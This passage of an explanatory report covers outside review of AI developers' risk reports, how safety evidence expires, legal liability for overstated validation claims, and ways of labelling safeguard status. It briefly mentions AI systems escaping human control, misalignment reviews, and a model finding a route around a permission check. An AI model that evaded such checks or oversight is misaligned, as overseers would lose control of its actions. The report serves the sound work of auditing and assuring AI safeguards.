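- METR's earlier experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

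METR also disputed the reasoning from the survey to the conclusion. Even if AI cannot replace researchers, it could speed up research dangerously, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without argument, that automation would become dangerous sooner in AI research than in fields such as biology. A larger and better-worded survey would not have fixed either problem.

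METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its conclusion. An assessor who reported only "we agree" would have hidden that Anthropic's method could just as easily have supported a false conclusion about a more capable model.

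Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed sensitive passages. It did neither, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. Still, the right to veto limits independence, and Srivastava's levels do not capture this because they concern reporting lines and money. METR wants companies to be able to redact but not veto.

### What happens when the assessors see more

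Anthropic kept its veto over a later review of a different section of its August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the report alone, and Anthropic again redacted nothing. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's.

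In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. But the deeper access led it to think the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers could check much less of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

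Brundage and colleagues consider redacted public reports acceptable if the company's board sees the full version. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that the field cannot develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Cotra's position seems right for now, because readers can trust a financial audit without seeing the client's invoices only when they know which accounting rules the auditor applied, and AI evaluators have no comparable rules. Where the evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access could at least check the first one's reasoning.

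### Why results go out of date

Outside reviews take time, and developers keep building new models in the meantime. METR reviewed the February report from 6 March to 27 April. By the end of that review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's November review appeared sixteen weeks after the date of the models it assessed.

A test result applies only to the version and configuration tested, and a company can change the configuration at any time, for instance by relaxing a filter or sending some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest examining slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, reviewing each release or serious incident when it happens, and monitoring the configuration automatically for changes. Certificates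 should state the conditions they depend on, and lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. There is not yet any agreement on how large a change should cause a certificate to lapse or be downgraded.

No log of changes to the system will reveal that attackers have learned a new method, so evidence needs an expiry date as well.

### Expiry by date

The retirement of FIPS 140-2, the older US standard for encryption modules, is a large-scale example of validations expiring on a set date. NIST began validating modules under its successor, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020, and stopped accepting most new submissions under the old standard in April 2022. It let existing FIPS 140-2 certificates stay active until 21 September 2026 and scheduled them to move to a historical list after that. Federal agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems but not in new ones. If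 NIST revokes a certificate, agencies must stop using the module.

The modules did not become weaker on 21 September. A fixed expiry date is easy for a buyer to check, and it gave agencies years to plan. Letting them keep the old modules for a while avoided a sudden and risky replacement of working encryption. But a fixed date does not reflect what has happened to a particular product. Good evidence expires even if nobody has changed the module, and the date alone does not alert buyers if a vendor changes a module a month after the test.

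### Evidence that names its dependencies

In R-BED, which Srivastava published in November 2026, evidence can expire because of a date or because of a change. Each entry in its Evidence Validity Register records the claim, the exact configuration and conditions of the test, the date, the person responsible and a date for review. An entry may also have a final expiry date. It lists the parts of the system that the evidence depends on, and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a part changes, a table gives the default consequence:

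| Size of the change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone repeats the test, although it can support an existing authorisation until a stated deadline. Once evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and whoever authorised the system must reconsider the authorisation if they relied on that claim.

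Suppose the request classifier and the assistant run on the same language model, and the company replaces that model. The classifier's clean run on 3,000 requests depended on the old model, so it no longer supports any claim about the classifier now in use. Even if the new model is better in every way, nobody has measured the classifier's miss rate with it. The permission check is an ordinary program that looks up a tool in the user's list. The programmers tested it with made-up calls, without involving the model, so those results remain valid.

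When testers sent 40 requests that lacked permission through the whole service, the model was involved. A new model might find another way to send an email that avoids the check, so this test would at least have to be repeated, although the tests of the check alone would not. If the company instead kept the old model and added a calendar tool, the classifier's result would still hold, but somebody would have to confirm that the permission check covers the calendar.

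This is more sensible than repeating every test after every change, or none. But it relies on people declaring the right dependencies. In Srivastava's example, an AI agent gives customers refunds, and a separate program is supposed to reject any refund above a limit, whatever the model does. Srivastava still lists the evidence for this program as critically dependent on the model, so a major model update invalidates that evidence. This may be reasonable caution, or it may require an unnecessary retest.

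Leaving out a dependency is worse, because the company will go on trusting evidence that has expired. If an entry lists no dependencies at all, R-BED requires a retest after any change larger than a patch, but it cannot detect that a list is missing one. People forget to include things like the setting that kept Anthropic's classifiers off. Small changes can also add up. According to the table, evidence would still count as valid after fifty patches to a part rated "relevant", even if together they amounted to a new system. Srivastava acknowledges this and suggests that organisations set their own limit on accumulated changes.

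R-BED is untested. The refund agent and all its results are invented, and the only software for the register is a demonstration script. Srivastava proposes seven studies of the method, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost, but nobody has done any of them. A company could start by keeping a register for a year while still repeating all its tests after each major change. It could count how often a repeated test contradicted evidence the register still listed as valid.

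## What does the law do about claims that overstate what was validated?

A company that tells customers, the government or investors more than its evidence supports may be breaking the law, though no law requires companies to keep a register like Srivastava's. US law has no general rule about the word "validated", and the legal test depends mainly on whom the company misled.

### Advertisers need their evidence first

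The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive advertising. Its policy statement (FTC, 1984), which it still applies, requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. This includes claims that an advertisement only implies, if that interpretation is reasonable. How much evidence the company needs depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much evidence experts consider enough.

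The order of events matters. Suppose the company with the AI assistant advertises in January that its request classifier misses fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000, but doesn't test the classifier until March. Even if the March test is clean, the company broke the rule in January. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how strict an order should be, but that evidence does not excuse the company. (Falsity is a separate charge, for which the date of the evidence is irrelevant.)

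An advertiser who mentions evidence, for example with the words "tests prove", must have at least that evidence. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a stricter standard for claims about safety features, which need scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Misstating the level or type of evidence is itself deceptive. Customers could reasonably take "our four-layer safety system has been validated" to mean that someone had tested four working layers together. The company would probably need evidence of exactly that, which it doesn't have.

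These rules also apply to companies that sell only to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, notes that many of the FTC's recent cases about exaggerated AI claims involve business customers. Fleischaker also advises companies to distinguish planned capabilities from current ones, because a present-tense claim needs evidence about the present. The National Advertising Division, an industry body whose decisions are not binding, has objected to companies advertising AI features as available before their release. An advertisement that described the unbuilt log in the present tense would have the same fault.

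### What three companies advertised and what the evidence showed

Between November 2024 and August 2025, the FTC brought and settled cases against Evolv (weapons scanners), IntelliVision (facial recognition software) and Workado (a detector of AI-written text). The table compares their advertising with the FTC's allegations, which come from its announcement of the Evolv case and its complaints *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* and *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. The allegation about Evolv's outside test comes from the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

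| Company | What it advertised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | They missed a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student, and a more sensitive setting brought a 50% false alarm rate |
| Evolv | A "fully independent third party" validated the scanners | Evolv helped design the test and remove negative findings from the report |
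| IntelliVision | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the best 100 algorithms on one of NIST's error measures in December 2023 |
| IntelliVision | Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates in NIST's tests differed by sex and region of birth |
| IntelliVision | Trained on millions of faces | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies |
| IntelliVision | A photo or video cannot fool the system | Its tests were insufficient for so absolute a claim |
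| Workado | 98.3% accuracy in telling AI text from human text | At best 74.5% on non-academic text, with only 53.2% of AI text detected |

Workado's 98.3% was a real test result, but for the wrong kind of text. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, and advertised that it could also recognise the output of several other AI models. It ran no tests of its own for either use. The students had published lower figures for non-academic text, which Workado could have found without testing anything.

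Such figures are easy to misreport. The FTC gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text when it announced the case in April 2025, but the 53.2% in the complaint is the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. Accuracy also counts the human-written text it classified correctly.

In the Evolv case, the FTC also objected to how the company described who had done the testing. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security ran the test, but the FTC alleged that Evolv had influenced the test and the report, and had sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. An outside laboratory's name on a report is weak evidence of independence if the reader doesn't know who designed the test and edited the results. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* adds that the public version of the report had 25 pages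 and a fuller version had 52. According to the fuller version, the scanners detected most guns but only 58% of knives.

The settlement addresses this kind of selective reporting. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if its evidence is sufficient when considered with all other relevant and reliable evidence. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It said the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core effectiveness of its scanners.

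IntelliVision's claims were hard to support because they were absolute. The zero-failure bound never reaches zero, no matter how many photographs fail to fool a system, so no ordinary test could have established that a photo *cannot* fool it. Ferguson also supported the charge about "zero bias," a phrase that might seem too vague to refute, on the ground that the software's error rates differed substantially between groups.

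The penalties in these cases were mild. Evolv had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but the order did not require refunds, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC cannot obtain money under the legal provision it used against Evolv. The final order against Workado requires the company to have evidence for its claims when it makes them, keep that evidence, and notify customers of the settlement. Other cases do involve payments, such as the orders the FTC (2026) finalised in August 2026, which require Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

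The FTC has become more cautious about some other AI cases. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews, after concluding that the complaint did not describe a violation. But that case was about what customers might do with a product, and the FTC brought more than a dozen cases about exaggerated AI claims in 2025. It is less clear how good the evidence for an AI product must be. Crowell & Moring (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025) describes the standards as still developing and expects them to require information about both training and testing.

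### Certifying controls to the government

The False Claims Act prohibits knowingly submitting a false claim for payment to the US government. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor can be liable without intending to deceive anyone. The false statement must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. A contractor that loses at trial owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of what it recovers.

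Many defence contractors must implement the controls in NIST SP 800-171, which is meant for companies that hold sensitive government information, and report a score for how far they have done so. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing requirement, down to −203. LOGZONE, which provided logistics services to the US Navy, gave itself the full 110. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) reports that government assessors put the score at −170.

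In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, twice the $253,572 in restitution. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* begins by describing a payment for "knowingly failing to comply" with the requirements. The word "allegations" appears later, and only the last paragraph mentions that nobody has determined liability. Someone who reads only the beginning will probably think a court found against the company.

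Honeywell Aerospace, a larger contractor, settled two months later. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), it pays $2,042,518.80 over allegations that two of its networks did not comply with SP 800-171 between April 2020 and December 2023. The agreement is not an admission of liability. A whistleblower brought the case in March 2022 and receives $375,823.46, about 18% of the settlement. In 2025 the Justice Department announced an $8.4 million settlement with Raytheon and Nightwing over Raytheon's alleged failure to meet cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts between 2015 and 2021.

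The government does not need to show that anyone stole data in such a case, because the falsehood is about the contractor's compliance. For the same reason, the law punishes a contractor for claiming a control that does not exist, such as by marking a "planned" control as "implemented", but does little about a control that exists as required and works badly. A contractor that truthfully certifies that it runs a classifier makes no false claim, however often the classifier fails, unless the contract limits its failure rate.

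### SolarWinds and its security statement

Under securities law, a company commits fraud if it deliberately or recklessly makes a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would consider important. In its case against SolarWinds, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces this law, tried to apply it to a description of security controls.

SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. In December 2020, it emerged that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russia, had hidden malicious code in updates to one of its products. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. For years, the company had published a "Security Statement" for customers on its website. In it, SolarWinds said that it followed NIST's cybersecurity framework, developed its software securely, monitored its networks, enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access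 to what their jobs required.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It alleged that the company's staff knew of serious and lasting weaknesses in its access controls and passwords. For example, many employees had administrator rights they did not need, and one server password was "solarwinds123".

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found the company's general praise of its own security, in press releases and blog posts, too vague to mislead an investor. He also rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity was a failure of "internal accounting controls". That argument would have let the agency penalise poor security without identifying any false statement. But he let the fraud claim about the Security Statement continue, because its assurances about passwords and access were specific enough to be false. It did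 not matter that the company had written the page for customers, since investors could read it too.

At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation. The SEC never had to prove them. On 20 November 2025 it agreed with the defendants to dismiss the rest of the case permanently, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

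No court has decided whether the Security Statement was false, or whether SolarWinds or Brown intended to deceive anyone. The case also did not establish how much must be wrong before a general description becomes misleading. If a company writes that it enforces strong passwords, but 5% of its systems accept weak ones, whether the statement is false probably depends on which systems they are and what the company knew. Judge Engelmayer's ruling may persuade other judges, but it does not bind them.

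### California's rule for frontier AI

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies more directly to claims about AI safeguards. Under the law, a frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for instance, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

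Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about their "implementation of, or compliance with" it. Neither rule applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

This exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith. A developer that sincerely states that its classifiers protect every route to its model, but has never checked, would not qualify if a reasonable developer would have checked. This could be hard to judge. When Anthropic rated biological risk in February 2026, it overlooked the feedback platforms where its classifiers were off. Nothing suggests that the company doubted the rating when it published it, but people could reasonably disagree about how thoroughly it should have looked for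 such gaps. No court has yet explained what "reasonable" requires here.

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The same penalty applies to a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, even if it has made no false statement. SB 53 also protects certain employees from retaliation for reporting violations, although it doesn't pay them as the False Claims Act does.

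In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and did not require those safeguards for this model. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53.

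### What the EU code asks developers to justify

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter must send a model report to the EU's AI Office by the time they release a model.

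In this report the developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. It must explain what safety margin it left, what conditions would invalidate the justification, and how it decided to go ahead. It must also give the results of its evaluations, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and describe its safeguards and their limitations. If no independent outsiders evaluated the model, the developer must justify that too. It must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds.

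The code requires a developer that lists a safeguard, such as a classifier, to explain how far it reduces the risk and when it might fail. But the code does not set a maximum failure rate, and the public may see only a summary.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. There is no sign yet of a fine under these powers, but they are only four months old.

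### Does liability make companies say less?

A company's lawyers might well advise it to publish as little as possible. Claiming that version 2.1 of a classifier misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests requires evidence and may turn out to be wrong, whereas saying that the company "takes safety extremely seriously" carries almost no legal risk. ANA (2024), the US advertisers' association, explains that companies need no evidence for "puffery", which includes obvious exaggeration and claims nobody can measure. In the SolarWinds ruling, the court likewise dismissed claims based on the company's vague praise but not those based on its specific statements about passwords. SB 53 may encourage large developers to promise less in their frameworks, because they can be penalised for breaking their promises.

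Companies may also withhold claims that are useful and probably true. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* discusses cereal advertisements that gave health information. The harm would have been small if the information was wrong, the benefit would have been very large if it was right, and competitors responded with their own health information. The paper argues that regulators should weigh such harms and benefits case by case. The argument is good for cereal, and the FTC's list of factors allows for it. It is weaker for safeguards, because a school that wrongly believes a scanner finds every weapon may give up other precautions.

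Mandatory reporting removes much of the incentive to stay silent. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, by the time they release a new frontier model. Developers that have signed the EU code must send their justification to regulators even if it reflects badly on them. SB 53's good-faith exception should also make honest developers less afraid to publish an estimate that may prove wrong, especially if they have recorded the evidence for it.

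These measures do less to prevent vague claims. A developer can satisfy a duty to publish a summary without naming the version it tested or giving a failure rate, and SB 53 lets it remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or security. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The EU code is better because it requires reasons and limitations, but mostly for the AI Office's benefit. Liability and mandatory reporting together probably produce more honest disclosure than either alone, but a customer could still receive a truthful document and not learn from it which safeguards anyone has tested.

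## How should a report show the status of each component?

A truthful report is still hard to use if readers have to piece together the status of each safeguard from forty pages. Most developers therefore condense the status into a label, such as a level on a scale, a badge, or a word in a table. Readers need to know what each label leaves out, because otherwise they tend to assume the most favorable meaning.

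### Scales and badges

The best-known scale is NASA's set of technology readiness levels, which managers use to judge whether a technology is ready for a mission. Stan Sadin of NASA devised it in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency later extended it to nine.

| Level | What engineers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application |
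| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function is possible |
| 4 | Made a component work in the laboratory |
| 5 | Made a component work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Made a prototype of the system or a subsystem work in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Made a prototype of the system work in space |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it for flight |
| 9 | Used the actual system successfully on a mission |

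The scale records where something worked, which many status reports omit. Under NASA's systems engineering handbook, engineers also lower a part's level to 5, at least initially, when they reuse it in a new design and a new environment. Ariane 4's inertial unit had flown successfully for years and would have been at level 9. On Ariane 5, this rule would have lowered it to level 5, which might have prompted someone to test it with the new rocket's trajectory.

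A readiness level does not measure how reliable the technology is. One successful mission can be enough for level 9, but by the zero-failure bound, one trial without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Engineers normally have much other evidence by then. The levels also do not account for attackers or how hard the next level will be to reach.

A level for each part also doesn't describe how well the parts fit together, so Brian Sauser and colleagues have proposed separate "integration readiness levels" for the connections. NASA's handbook gives a whole system the level of its least mature part. This makes sense for a rocket, which can't fly without a working fuel valve. But in the AI service from the earlier example, it would put the four safeguards as a whole at about level 2 because the log is only a design, and readers couldn't tell from this number that two safeguards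 are already running.

Srivastava's R-BED method has a ladder specifically for safeguards:

- *L0 Present:* the safeguard exists and someone has recorded it.
- *L1 Designed:* reviewers have checked that it works outside the AI model's own judgement, that the model controls no path around it, and that it fails safely.
- *L2 Observed:* its measured performance meets thresholds that someone fixed in advance.
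- *L3 Verified:* an independent party has verified that evidence.

Each level includes the ones below it. A team that tests its own safeguard can reach L2 at most, however many tests it runs. If a company relies on a safeguard to prevent severe or irreversible harm, the safeguard must reach L2, and Srivastava expects L3.

The ladder has no level for the unbuilt log, because even L0 requires a safeguard to exist. This makes the word "Designed" risky, since a reader who sees it alone will probably picture a blueprint, not a working safeguard that has passed a review. A safeguard that failed its performance test also stays at L1, the same level as one that nobody has measured. None of the four definitions covers whether the running system calls the safeguard, although a careful reviewer would presumably notice at L1 if it did not. The ladder, like the rest of R-BED, has not been tested.

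A third scheme grades evidence about a whole framework. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, combine 154 obligations from three sets of AI rules into 12 controls for traffic systems, and distinguish three levels of evidence for the resulting framework. At the first level, their software traced every link between obligations, controls and documents and found none broken. At the second, they applied the framework to four invented road systems. At the third, outside experts and practitioners would judge whether the links are right and whether the framework works in the field. The table marks this level "Outstanding" because nobody has done it yet.

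The table has a "Cannot support" column, which other schemes would do well to copy. The first level cannot support claims about whether experts would agree with the links, and the second cannot support claims about whether the framework would satisfy an auditor or be usable in practice.

Even so, another of the paper's labels is misleading. Butt and colleagues score how fully each road system exercises the framework, and call the highest score, 0.94 for a city intersection, "production-grade". Half of the score depends on how many AI components are in each of the system's active tiers (vehicle, roadside and cloud), a fifth on how many of them are high-risk, and the rest on how many organisations own them. The score does not measure whether anything works, and the intersection exists only as a description the team wrote.

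The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, awards badges to research papers. "Artifacts Available" means that the paper's data or code is in a permanent public archive, whether or not anyone has checked its quality. "Functional" and "Reusable" mean that reviewers examined the material and could run it. "Results Reproduced" means that another team obtained the main results partly by using the original team's material, and "Results Replicated" means that another team obtained them without it.

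Separate badges are more informative than a single grade, because one grade can't show both whether code is public and how well it works. But the badges don't show which results a second team checked most closely, and a team that reruns the original code may repeat any mistakes in it. ACM also swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so a reader needs to know which version of the rules a badge follows.

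A single scale also works badly for rating two things at once. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that predict the consequences of actions, classifies evidence separately by what a test isolated and by how close to real use it measured the outcome. For example, one model predicts which spaces around a car will be occupied. The evidence is direct because researchers tested the model itself, but they measured only its predictions and the routes planned from them, not actual driving. The survey labels individual results rather than whole papers, since one paper may contain different kinds of evidence. If a claim lacks a required detail, such as the version or the operating assumptions, the survey marks it "incomplete rather than upgraded by interpretation".

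### When a headline goes further than its table

A table can give each component its own status, but someone still has to summarise it. Several 2026 papers on AI agents and software verification include careful status tables or statements of scope, but some of their summaries claim too much.

Oswal and Cadeddu divide the control of AI agents into five functions: finding agents, identifying them, authorising their actions, recording what happened, and checking what the agents are made of. According to the abstract, four of the five are "built and running in private pilots", but the status table lists only three as "Built" and the other two as "Partial".

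The abstract does mention that the fifth function is not yet integrated. The other partial one, finding agents, has two halves. The running half records when an agent requests an action the system doesn't define. The other half is supposed to scan code for unregistered agents, but it exists as a "tested library with no execution path", so nothing in the system calls it.

Oswal and Cadeddu include this function because identifying agents, authorising their actions and recording what happened all depend on the agent's participation, so none of them can detect an agent that never presents itself. The half of the function that is running also depends on the agent's participation, so by the paper's own argument the unconnected half is essential. Someone who read only the abstract would reasonably think that the system can already find unregistered agents.

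The two "Partial" entries also describe different situations. One function is half in operation, while the other is built as separate developer tools and isn't yet used when an agent asks for permission to act. It would be clearer to split any such row until each part has one status. Splitting the first function would give six rows, with four parts running, one built but unconnected, and one built as separate tools, so an accurate summary would be "four of six".

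Oswal and Cadeddu warn readers to distrust a status table that mixes up "built" and "wired", and their own table shows precisely what is missing, so they were not trying to hide anything. But many more people read abstracts than status tables, so whoever writes the summary should take its component counts from the finished table.

The gap between headline and evidence is bigger in Tallam (2026), *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. In the abstract, Tallam promises to "demonstrate the foreclosure of seven production-agent threats", but later describes the architecture as a specification and reports no measurements of a deployed system. Tallam built and measured the core program that makes decisions, using simulated versions of the agent and of the parts that enforce the decisions. This program replayed examples of two of the seven threats. For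 the other five, the demonstration is a written argument about how the architecture would respond.

The abstract also gives the program's decision time as "single-digit microseconds", but two of the five averages in the detailed results are above ten (11.0 and 15.4). The difference hardly matters in practice, since the time allowed for an agent's action is at least 100,000 microseconds. The abstract does state that the full system has not yet been tested, though a reader who stopped at "demonstrate" would miss this.

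A status table can also be wrong. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes AI agents that help dispatchers at a mine, and marks each part of the system as "implemented", "reference design" or "future work". The health and safety rule checks are only a reference design, so the system does not enforce them yet. For now, whether the agents escalate dangerous actions to a human depends on their configuration.

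A second table, which lists evaluation tools, gives the status "Active and blocking" with the comment "Safety validation layer in the testing environment". Other comments in this table seem to be in the wrong rows. The table describes one tool as unreachable, in the words the text uses for a prediction agent, and another as the source of model calls that the text attributes to the monitoring agents. This looks like an editing mistake, but someone who read only this table could easily conclude that the safety rules are in force. A status table therefore needs checking against the system, preferably by someone who did not write it.

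That table also has a useful label, "Implemented, not exercised". It would fit the halt switch in the earlier example, whose code exists but has never run in the service.

Hickey's table avoids most of these problems by giving the evidence beside each status. Of its nine entries, three are built, one is a prototype, four are proposals, and one is a study that has not started. For two of the proposals, the evidence is "Defined in this paper", which makes clear that they are not working software. The prototype's entry includes a warning that its "toolchain" is "not current", so it may no longer be easy to run. One component, a mathematical model of a processor, is listed as "Built and validated". That would be vague on its own, but the table points to a public repository. According to the text, the model was checked against a separately built model, and against real processors where that comparison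 was impossible.

### How assurance cases mark gaps

A table shows the status of each component well, but is poor at showing how the components together support a claim about the whole system. An assurance case shows this with a structured argument, and the main notations include symbols for missing parts of the argument.

In Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly and others developed at the University of York in the 1990s, an argument is a diagram. Its top box contains the main claim, called a goal. Lines lead down to smaller goals and finally to circles that stand for evidence. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning the argument's author has not yet supported it. Assumptions have a separate symbol.

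The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard from the Object Management Group, lets different software tools exchange such arguments. An author can mark a claim as *needs support* if the argument for it is still to come, *assumed* if the author takes it as true without argument, or *defeated* if counter-evidence has overturned it.

For the log, the company should mark "The code follows the design" as needing support, because it can and should supply evidence once it has written the code. It may mark "At least one outside organisation keeps the hourly hashes" as assumed, because it doesn't control those organisations. If it marked both as assumed, readers would not know that the first claim still needs evidence.

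*SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) shows how strictly software can enforce these marks. The paper's tool chooses how to arrange safety functions on the processor cores of an embedded system. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks the design and records each result. A third program writes the safety argument, but only if every branch ends in either evidence that cites a passed check or an undeveloped goal with a stated reason. A missing record counts as a failed check, so a check that nobody ran cannot appear as passed.

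In the arguments the tool generated, between 49% and 62% of the branches ended in a passed check. The rest ended in claims that no arrangement of cores could establish. For instance, if one component checks another's output, the records can show that the two run on different cores, so that a fault in one core need not disable both. The records can't show that the checker would detect a wrong value, and the tool leaves that goal undeveloped.

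These rules ensure that nothing unchecked appears as checked, but Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki concede that the argument may still be inadequate. An early version of the tool had no entry in its catalogue of safety methods for protecting a component with three separately written programs. For one such component, it produced an argument that passed every structural check but based the component's safety on the development process alone. The tool now produces no argument if the catalogue lacks the component's method.

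The first version of the checking program copied several values from the design it was supposed to check, and it accepted some designs that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki had corrupted on purpose. They rewrote it to calculate those values itself. The checker still reads the same input as the program that produced the design, so a mistake in the input can affect both. Every argument the tool produces lists this as an assumption.

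### Do assurance cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format invites confirmation bias. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could cause an accident. Marking a goal as undeveloped does little to counter confirmation bias, because an author can mark only the gaps they have noticed.

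The Nimrod aircraft's safety case is the standard example of one whose writers assumed from the start that the system was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", rather than abolishing them, to remind their writers to look for danger.

The Nimrod case was badly done, as defenders of assurance cases say, but a method that is easy to do badly needs safeguards. Newer methods build the search for problems into the argument. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, authors look for *defeaters*, reasons why the argument might be wrong. They must then refute each defeater, change the argument, or openly accept the remaining doubt. *Eliminative argumentation*, an earlier method from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes three types of doubt.

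Suppose the company claims that the halt switch stops every task within a second, and cites 10,000 successful trials in a laboratory copy of the service. A reviewer could doubt the claim itself, because a program that the assistant started may keep running after the assistant stops. The reviewer could also doubt the evidence, because the laboratory timer may have been wrong. Finally, the reviewer could accept the evidence, and accept that the claim may be true, but doubt that the evidence supports the claim, because the laboratory copy may differ from the real service. Investigating this third doubt would quickly reveal that nothing in the real service calls the switch, which is its main problem.

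This is a good but partial answer to Leveson. The people who choose the doubts may have the same bias as the people who wrote the argument, and a company could look thorough by listing ten weak objections and refuting them all. Choosing inexperienced testers creates the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. Someone outside the team should propose the defeaters, and the refuted ones should stay in the published case so that readers can see how hard anyone tried to defeat the argument. SafeDSE leaves the search for defeaters to the engineer. There is still little experimental evidence on whether assurance cases, with or without defeaters, lead to safer systems than other ways of presenting the same evidence.

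### Is pass or fail enough?

A simple pass or fail has advantages. It forces someone to set a threshold, as FedRAMP's pilot rules for cloud services did. A buyer comparing hundreds of products can use it, and it is harder to soften than a phrase like "substantially complete".

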